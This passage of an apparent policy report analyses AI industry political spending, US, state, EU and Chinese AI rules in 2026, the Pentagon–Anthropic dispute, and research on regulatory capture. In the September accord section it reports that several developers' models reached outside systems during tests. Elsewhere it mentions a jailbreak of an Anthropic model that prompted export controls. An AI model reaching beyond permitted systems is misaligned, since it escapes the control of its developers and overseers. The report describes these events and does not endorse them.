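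The result is consistent with almost any effect of AI money. The 35% that Bores received could reflect a gain of 6 points from the advertisements for him and a loss of 6 from the attacks, in which case the AI groups' spending had no net effect. It could also reflect a loss of 6 points from the attacks and no gain from the supporting advertisements. In that case the attacks decided the race, because he lost by only 4.1 points.

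The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, said in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and he credited the backlash for Bores's rise. But little-known candidates often poll badly early on, and Bores also had more than $18 million of supporting advertisements, so the polls can't show how much of his rise came from the backlash and how much from ordinary campaigning.

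The election probably made little difference to AI policy. Even if Leading the Future's money had decided it, one supporter of AI regulation would have replaced another. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Carson said of the choice between the two men, "We win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

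Its donors may care more about legislators elsewhere. Kovacevich thinks both sides are partly signaling to other politicians, one that it will attack them for proposing rules without the industry's input and the other that it will defend them. If the threat works, election results won't show it, because the frightened legislator never introduces a bill. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, wasn't frightened when the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He won a state senate seat in June while campaigning against AI money. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare how many safety bills legislators introduced before and after the attacks on Bores, preferably with separate counts for legislators who could lose to a well-funded challenger and those who couldn't.

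Results from other races are also hard to interpret. By late June, AI groups had taken part in about 35 elections, usually on the side of incumbents, who mostly win anyway. A safe incumbent's win doesn't show that the groups' spending changed any votes, although the winner may still be grateful for it. Rogelberg concluded that the companies were getting very little for their money, though Kovacevich thought it too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure. AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in one survey of what mattered to voters, which also limits how much a candidate can gain or lose by taking a position on it.

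### Staff, grants and dependence

People who move between government and industry bring contacts and expertise. Carson's time in Congress presumably helps Public First, and Brown and colleagues report that Leading the Future's donors include former members of Trump's administration. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may treat it leniently, but a government that refused to hire people with industry experience would understand AI less well. Comparing the decisions of officials who later joined a developer with those of colleagues in the same office who didn't would be more useful than counting moves, which can't separate these effects.

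Grants could have a similar influence on researchers. Outside groups that hope for some of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion may hesitate to criticise OpenAI. The concern is plausible, but the size of the grants doesn't show that anyone has kept quiet.

Government contracts may matter more, because public agencies can come to depend on a supplier. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, according to the Washington Examiner. Such an offer makes sense if agencies build their work around the model and later find it expensive to switch, and competition gives each developer a reason to make one before its rivals do. A company whose system runs a tax office or a hospital booking service could then warn that a strict rule would interrupt service.

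So far, dependence has given Anthropic little protection. In February 2026 the administration told every federal agency to stop using its technology, despite its $1 offer. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls took its models offline, and customers lost access to a product that many relied on. Axios described a scramble to negotiate at Anthropic, but not in the government. Agencies could probably still switch to another developer's model. Switching would be harder if the market shrank to one or two suppliers, or if agencies handed over work that their own staff no longer knew how to do.

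## What governments have done and the reasons they give

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from public use. Three months later it signed a safety accord with Anthropic, but the accord carries no penalties. An order to one company is not a binding rule on frontier developers, because the others can't learn from it what they have to do.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Enforcement |
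|---|---|---|
| US review of models before release (June 2026) | Voluntary | No penalty |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models (June 2026) | Binding, lifted the same month | Enforced |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | No penalty |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding since January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Not yet possible |
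| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| British government testing | Voluntary | No penalty |
| China's rules for public AI services | Binding since August 2023 | Providers must register before launch |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Voluntary | No penalty |

### Reviews and sudden orders in Washington

On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked a Biden-era order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, he told officials to end the Biden administration's other measures to regulate advanced AI.

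The White House changed course in spring 2026, when new models proved very good at finding security flaws in software. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) said the administration was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models. On 2 June Trump signed an order that invited developers to submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that this review closely resembles the requirement he had revoked, except that it is voluntary.

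The export controls followed about two weeks later. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) recount in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify withdrawing them. The administration then imposed the controls. Because Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users in real time, it shut off public access worldwide. White House officials at first demanded that Anthropic guarantee nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 30 June, and Anthropic said it had blocked that specific jailbreak.

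This binding action, enforced for security reasons, is evidence that the government has not simply been passive, but it set no lasting standard. Dean Ball, main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan and by then about to join OpenAI, said the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret", which means developers can't prepare for them.

At the end of June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners for about two weeks at the White House's request. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House official later insisted that "no such permission is required or granted". That was formally true, but the government had just forced a rival's models offline, so OpenAI's cooperation is poor evidence that voluntary review works without a threat. In August the government and the leading developers agreed on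 a new voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials did not publish it.

### The September accord

The accord of 29 September asks the six companies for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
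2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The wording about hacking had a recent cause. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests.

Banks organise their controls in much the same way, but a bank that neglects them answers to a regulator. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of repercussions for a company that breaks the accord. Companies also appear to be free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, so a company might weaken its outside audit without being noticed. In Gan's model, even well-run audits of this kind do not change the speed of the race.

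The signatories and the government already disagree about what they signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. A task force can advise and coordinate, but it can't fine a developer unless a law allows it.

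### Bills in Congress

On the day of the accord, a Republican senator blocked the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, an AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats, and his office said that Ted Cruz objected. The objection does not show how a majority would have voted. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) describes a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, which Warner had introduced in July to make government testing mandatory.

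Congress has many proposals before it. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) tracks the oldest one in this table, and Lau and colleagues describe the others.

| Bill | Main requirement | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department tests the most powerful models; fines of at least $1 million a day | Sent to committee, September 2025 |
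| Great American AI Act | Published frameworks, two outside audits a year, incident reports | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act | Government testing before deployment | Introduced, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems | Introduced, July 2026 |

A dispute over state laws has made agreement harder. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Safety advocates and labour groups criticised this provision. The bill also ties the acceptable level of protection against catastrophe to the expected benefits of frontier AI, so a developer could try to defend a larger risk by promising a larger benefit. Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but their draft would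 also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Each side wants the other to concede first. Supporters of light rules will accept federal duties in exchange for an end to state laws, while supporters of strict rules won't give up the state laws until they know the federal duties are strong. Talks can fail this way even when most legislators want some kind of law. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September.

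### State laws and the attempts to override them

California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties starting in January. Illinois followed with its own safety law in July 2026, which Anthropic endorsed.

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and a later attempt to put a ban into the annual defence bill also failed. Trump then issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) reports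 that the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though, and by April two agencies had failed to deliver documents expected under the order, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted.

The state laws are binding, but their penalties are small. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. Under the Great American AI Act, the fine for a violation would be up to $1 million a day, roughly half a percent of the company's daily revenue. These laws depend mainly on publicity and on companies' reluctance to break the law openly. They may still have some effect, since developers published fuller safety frameworks as the legal deadlines approached.

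### Europe, Britain, China and the United Nations

The European Union has gone furthest among democratic governments in regulating AI. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about eleven days' revenue, compared with eight minutes' revenue for California's fine.

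Enforcement remains largely untested because four months is a short time to investigate and fine a company. Models already on the market in August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerns high-risk uses, such as hiring, and leaves the core duties on developers of general-purpose models in place. The Commission also had to bargain with Anthropic for access to Mythos, and confirmed in June 2026 that they had reached an agreement, two months after the model's launch.

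Britain has an AI Security Institute with technical skill, but developers choose whether to let it test their models. Chinese providers must pass a security assessment and register before offering many AI services to the public. Regulators enforce these rules, which mostly cover the content models may produce and do not limit how capable models may become.

International measures have been weaker. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" but setting no deadlines or common limits, The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year.

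The American federal government is passive about general safety rules, but not in how it treats individual companies. The European Union and China are not passive, and California is passive only in that it requires little.

### The Pentagon dispute

The federal government's most forceful action against a developer was over the developer's limits on military use. *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) traces the dispute to January, when Anthropic and the defence contractor Palantir reportedly disagreed over Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic disputes that account. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, while Anthropic held to its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

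Claude was then the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, which should have given Anthropic bargaining power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government compel companies to support national defence. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which no government had publicly done to an American firm before. Both directives allowed six months to phase Claude out, and the military reportedly used it for strikes on Iran despite the ban.

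Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. xAI had made a similar deal the week before. Anthropic's refusal therefore deprived the Pentagon of one supplier for a few months, and the threat to replace Anthropic was believable because it had rivals. A sole supplier could probably have held out longer, but the government might then have carried out its threat to compel it.

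The dispute also hurt OpenAI. More than 60 of its employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and Claude rose to the top of the app store charts. Altman admitted that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and in early March OpenAI announced new contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans. Axios noted that critics thought the agreement still left broad room for surveillance. If the Pentagon could accept even part of what Anthropic had asked for, it was probably not objecting only to the wording of the limits. The government may have objected as much to a supplier that enforced limits itself and argued about them in public.

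The courts have split over similar questions. In March a federal court in California gave Anthropic a preliminary victory, and in August it found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

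In June Trump broadened the policy, ordering national security agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful uses of their products. This clear rule carries a real penalty for developers that are more restrictive than the law. The officials who wrote it could evidently write rules for AI companies when they wanted to.

### The race with China

The Trump administration's main argument for limiting regulation is that rules would help China. Its 2025 plan described "a race to achieve global dominance", and in November Reuters reported that Trump considered guardrails acceptable if they didn't leave America far behind.

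The argument is much stronger against a slowdown than against a review. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If they pause for a month while Chinese developers continue, they lose a month of that lead, and a longer pause loses more. A 30-day review of a finished model delays its release by a month, but the company can train the next one in the meantime, so the loss doesn't build up. Audits and incident reports needn't delay anything. Senator Mark Warner made the broader argument in a PBS News interview that the country can strengthen AI safety without losing the race (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). Chinese developers also compete under binding rules.

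The administration's other decisions fit the argument poorly. It let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. It also delayed adding companies to a trade blacklist, although an interagency committee had approved more than 100 for it, including DeepSeek. Lau and colleagues cite reports that a Commerce official wanted to avoid raising tensions. Officials have defended chip sales as a way to keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology, so they may still believe the argument. But if the government will accept some risk from Chinese competition for the sake of trade, it could also accept a little for safety.

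### Growth and investment

AI investment gives the government another reason to hold back from regulating. Axios reported in November that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and that an upward revision was partly due to the AI build-out. Trump has said that communities should oppose data centres only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor". Political scientists have long argued that governments avoid frightening investors even when no investor asks them to, because voters punish incumbents for a slump.

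This could explain why Washington hasn't limited the speed of development, since a limit might leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. But it is a poor reason to reject audits. If two audits a year cost Anthropic $20 million, a deliberately high guess, that would be about 0.03% of the $70 billion in commitments due within twelve months. California also depends heavily on the industry for jobs and taxes, yet it passed a law. And in June the administration took one of the largest developers' best models off the market, which it is unlikely to have done if it put growth above everything else.

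### Doubt about the danger

Governments may also wait because they don't know how large the risk is. Early rules can target the wrong danger and prove hard to change. But uncertainty is also a reason to find out more. For example, a rule that costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. If officials think the chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.4%, their average estimate is 0.8% and they reject the rule. If they then learned that the chance was 1.4%, they would have reason to adopt it.

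If they learned the true figure first, they would adopt the rule in the 1.4% case, for a net gain of $14 billion − $10 billion = $4 billion. They give that case a 50% chance, so the information is worth up to $2 billion to them. Mandatory tests and incident reports would cost far less. Uncertainty can therefore justify not setting a speed limit, but it strengthens the case for requiring developers to report what they know.

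The US government has sought more information since models became better at hacking, through voluntary reviews and secret benchmarks. This is consistent with officials being uncertain about the risks and trying to learn more. Trump's own words fit that explanation less well, because the Associated Press reported in September that he had called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Uncertainty also can't by itself explain why the EU and the US chose differently, since both were looking at the same models.

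### Opposition to regulation in principle

The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump still held the same view long after the summer's incidents. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This consistency is some evidence that the view is sincere. But industry donors were also active before the 2024 election, so the timing can't rule out their influence.

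But the way the administration treated Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't fit a general dislike of government interference. The administration has even discussed taking an ownership stake in OpenAI. It also tried to stop states from making their own choices, which is hard to reconcile with conservatives' usual respect for states' rights.

The US government has avoided a standing rule that would bind officials as well as companies. Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got access to new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A preference for discretion explains this pattern better than any of the four stated reasons alone. Officials might want discretion for honest reasons, because the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. But discretion also makes it easier to hand out favours and punishments, and it is seldom clear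 from the public record which purpose it served.

### What voters want

The United States has no federal AI safety law, although 80% of American adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. But voters had ranked AI near the bottom of the issues that mattered to them. When most people want something but few will change their vote over it, politicians can satisfy them with a small gesture, so one would expect a public signing with no penalties.

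Political attention to AI rose sharply in September. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick path to a law. The accord came two weeks later. It may have been a response to that pressure, a way of relieving it, or both.

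The new Congress will provide a better test of the four stated reasons. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If voters' indifference was what held Congress back, sustained public concern should now produce at least a binding duty to report incidents, which costs developers little and doesn't slow them down. If Congress doesn't pass even that while the public still wants it, the four reasons will be much harder to accept as the whole explanation for its inaction.

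## Interviews, documents and bills as evidence of regulatory capture

An official who warns that safety rules would help China may have reached that view independently or may have heard it from every company that visited. In the second case, regulatory capture could explain why a rule is missing, even though the official is sincere. Researchers have looked for capture in AI policy by interviewing experts, classifying news reports and analysing the comments that companies send to regulators. They can also compare a bill with the law it became.

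### From truck weights to technical information

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of capture in 1971, concluding that regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In one test, he compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were a new competitor to the railways, mainly over short distances. He found that limits tended to be stricter where railway journeys were short, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. His argument also covered many other restrictions on truckers, including rules on drivers and freight (ProMarket, 2021). According to the same article, his followers also point to the licensing of barbers and other occupations.

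By 2006, when the economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the research, "capture" could mean either a regulated monopoly manipulating the agency that is supposed to control it or, more broadly, special interests influencing any kind of government intervention. Economists had also studied means of influence other than money and votes, such as threatening officials and controlling the information they need.

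Later writers focused on information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's idea of "information capture", in which well-funded participants gain an advantage by sending regulators large amounts of technical material. *In Defense of the Revolving Door* (Wang, 2026) discusses cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's unspoken assumptions. Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon argue that AI companies also gain influence by controlling digital infrastructure that governments depend on, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026).

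These newer forms seem more likely in AI than firms buying a regulator outright, because developers know far more about their models than officials do. They are also harder to detect. Stigler could look for industry influence by comparing truck weight limits across dozens of states, but an official who adopted the industry's view over several years of meetings looks much like one who always held it.

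### Keeping rules out and keeping rivals out

An industry may want a rule that keeps competitors out, or it may want no rule at all. Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a single new major carrier. Pluralistic's *Beyond Revolving Doors and Against Regulatory Nihilism* describes how American internet providers wanted to end net neutrality, the principle that they should deliver all traffic equally well. President Trump put a former lawyer for Verizon, one of those providers, in charge of their regulator, which then repealed the rule.

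These two kinds of capture imply opposite behaviour. A company that wants to exclude rivals should ask for strict rules with high fixed costs and no exemption for small firms. A compliance bill of $20 million a year would be 0.03% of annualised third-quarter revenue for a company the size of Anthropic, but 40% of revenue for a start-up with $50 million in annual sales. A company that wants to avoid regulation should oppose such rules or try to weaken them.

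Anyone who accuses AI companies of regulatory capture needs to specify which kind, because if support for a rule and opposition to it both count as evidence, nothing the companies do could count against the accusation.

### A test for capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. On this definition, a harmful policy that officials would have chosen anyway isn't capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a policy that benefits the public. In practice, the definition requires evidence that:

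1. the rule, or the lack of one, departs from the public interest;
2. it serves the industry;
3. the industry's actions caused it.

The first condition is difficult because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. The third is difficult because a company and an official can want the same thing for different reasons. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes doesn't establish capture.

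One plausible account of regulatory capture in American radio fails this test. It holds that broadcasters captured the regulator to prevent it from opening more frequencies to competitors. But The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* recounts that radio engineers, manufacturers and amateurs had their own reasons for opposing expansion. The broadcasters were split, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

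### What seventeen interviews found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of the people they approached worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

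| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what officials learn | 9 |

Three of these four channels work by shaping what officials know or believe, which fits the newer theories better than Stigler's. One expert said the biggest channel of influence was "industry consensus", because governments tend to defer to a view that the whole industry seems to share.

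Yet most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had yet to make much money and so weren't trying to protect a market, an argument that is out of date now that Anthropic has had a $17 billion quarter. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars, which is still a good point about the most capable models.

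Interviews can reveal channels that leave no public record, such as private dinners with legislators. But the fact that 15 of the 17 experts pointed to agenda-setting doesn't show that it changed more rules than advocacy did. The list may also have prompted some answers, and experts outside the companies can only infer what the companies wanted. The ranking is also old. Only four experts pointed to donations and gifts, but they spoke about 18 months before Leading the Future began.

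### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) made a longer list of 27 mechanisms and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

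The researchers found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", which includes breaking or misinterpreting laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. Companies and officials most often justified lighter rules by saying that regulation stifles innovation or creates red tape.

The total depends heavily on a broad definition. The list includes training models on copyrighted books without permission, which may break the law but doesn't change a rule or influence a regulator. It also includes governments adopting the industry's framing. An official who sincerely thinks that regulation slows innovation could therefore count as an instance of capture, although a test of capture needs to establish whether such beliefs come from the industry.

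The choice of articles affected the results too. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the researchers' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. This difference reflects how people select and write news more than how often companies lobby.

Two people read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any case they couldn't agree on. This probably improved the final labels, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team using the same list could reach a quite different total.

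Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. Their list is most useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for. The 249 instances show that reporters often describe conduct that fits the list, but not that the conduct changed any rule.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final. Tran and colleagues used these comments to look for information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies, then counted the sources each comment cited. If information capture is happening, companies' comments should contain more technical evidence than other people's.

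Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to the associations.

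Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other groups did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Thirteen of those commenters were civil society organisations and ten were businesses.

This is good evidence against one version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm agencies with citations. It is weaker evidence against the idea that companies control what regulators know, because citations measure published evidence and a developer's advantage comes mostly from what it hasn't published. For example, a developer could write that a proposed safety test would delay each release by two months without citing anything, and the agency may have no way to check. A university could cite 50 papers and still not know how long the test would take.

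The study also can't show whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the proposals had not yet led to one. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text.

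### New York's RAISE Act, from bill to law

Comparing versions of one bill avoids some of these problems. An investigator only has to identify what changed, who wanted the change and who didn't, without defining the ideal law. New York's RAISE Act is a good case because the legislature passed a strong version in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a weaker one before signing it in December.

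| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
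| Time allowed for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Dedicated state office | None | New office within the financial regulator |

The industry had asked for most of the changes that weakened the bill. The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, called the bill unworkable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected in June that it was too broad and that multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations could endanger smaller companies. TechCrunch reported that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after technology companies lobbied against it. The Verge reported that more than 150 parents had asked the governor to sign the bill without changes, but she did not.

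This pattern fits capture that weakens a rule. Developers no longer face the provision that could have kept a model off the market, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell by 90%. But the industry did not get everything. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents survived, although California allows 15 days for most incidents, and the new office gives the state a staff that can follow the subject.

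The law does not fit the other kind of capture well, because a company trying to keep newcomers out would not want the main duties to begin at $500 million in revenue. That threshold protects start-ups but helps medium-sized challengers less. For a company just above it, $20 million in compliance costs would be 4% of revenue, more than a hundred times the share that Anthropic would pay.

It is less certain whether lobbying caused the changes. California had adopted its own law in September, between the two versions of New York's, and Hochul presented the final law as a common standard for both states. Governors have good reasons to want matching laws even if no company asks for them. President Trump's December order against state AI laws may also have encouraged caution. But companies had spent two years trying to influence California's rules, so copying them could have brought that influence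 to New York. Letters, meeting records and successive drafts from the governor's office would help show which explanation is right.

There are similar disputes about the European rules. Birhane and colleagues report that the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which officials drafted with industry participation, became weaker at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to narrow the AI Act itself by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computing power threshold for stricter duties. Both accounts suggest that companies influenced the rules, but any capture was partial, because Europe still ended up with binding duties and large fines.

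### Why the leading firms ask for regulation

The heads of the leading developers often ask for rules in public. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that an agency should license large AI models. In July 2026, he proposed an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in June that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*. That opinion article accuses Amodei of using such fears to crush competitors.

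Leading AI firms are commonly accused of regulatory capture. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", by which he means that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow. Econlib similarly saw Altman's licensing proposal as a barrier to entry. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word because the rules originated with big business.

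A company might instead want relief from the race. In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm can gain from a rule that slows everyone, including itself. Or its leaders might simply believe that the danger is real. These motives lead to some of the same requests, but they should differ in the details:

| Motive | Rule the company should prefer | What would count against this motive |
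|---|---|---|
| Protection from rivals | High fixed costs for everyone who enters the market | Support for exempting small developers |
| Relief from the race | Enforceable limits on all leading developers | Resistance to limits that would bind its rivals equally |
| Belief in the danger | Whatever reduces the danger most | Opposition to a useful rule because it is expensive |

Simple protectionism does not explain Anthropic's record well, because the company tentatively backed California's safety bill in 2024, when OpenAI was well ahead of it. But Anthropic was already one of the few leading firms, so barriers against newcomers could still have helped it. Its call for a common slowdown is consistent with both a desire for relief from the race and a belief that AI is dangerous, and these two motives are much harder to tell apart.

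OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2023, while Altman was calling in Washington for a licensing agency, the company lobbied European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk, as Time reported that June. It may have had honest objections to the European text. But Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which is a reason to compare speeches with lobbying documents.

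A request for regulation can be an attempt to reduce it. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, points out in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and an end to state AI laws. Companies that campaign for a federal law can end up with fewer duties if that law is weak and replaces stronger state laws. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may instead want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to catch up.

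Members of a coalition can also have different motives. The R Street Institute applies the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", which is named after bans on alcohol that Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. Sincere safety advocates and self-interested companies could likewise support the same AI rule, and the companies' self-interest wouldn't make the advocates wrong about the danger.

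In September 2026, the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that the standard model of regulatory capture doesn't apply to the AI companies. Cowen (2026), his co-writer on the blog Marginal Revolution, agreed in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* but proposed a different explanation. Cowen thinks Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk each sincerely believe the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. In his view, each therefore wants to win for reasons that feel altruistic, and cares more about winning in the market than about controlling a regulator.

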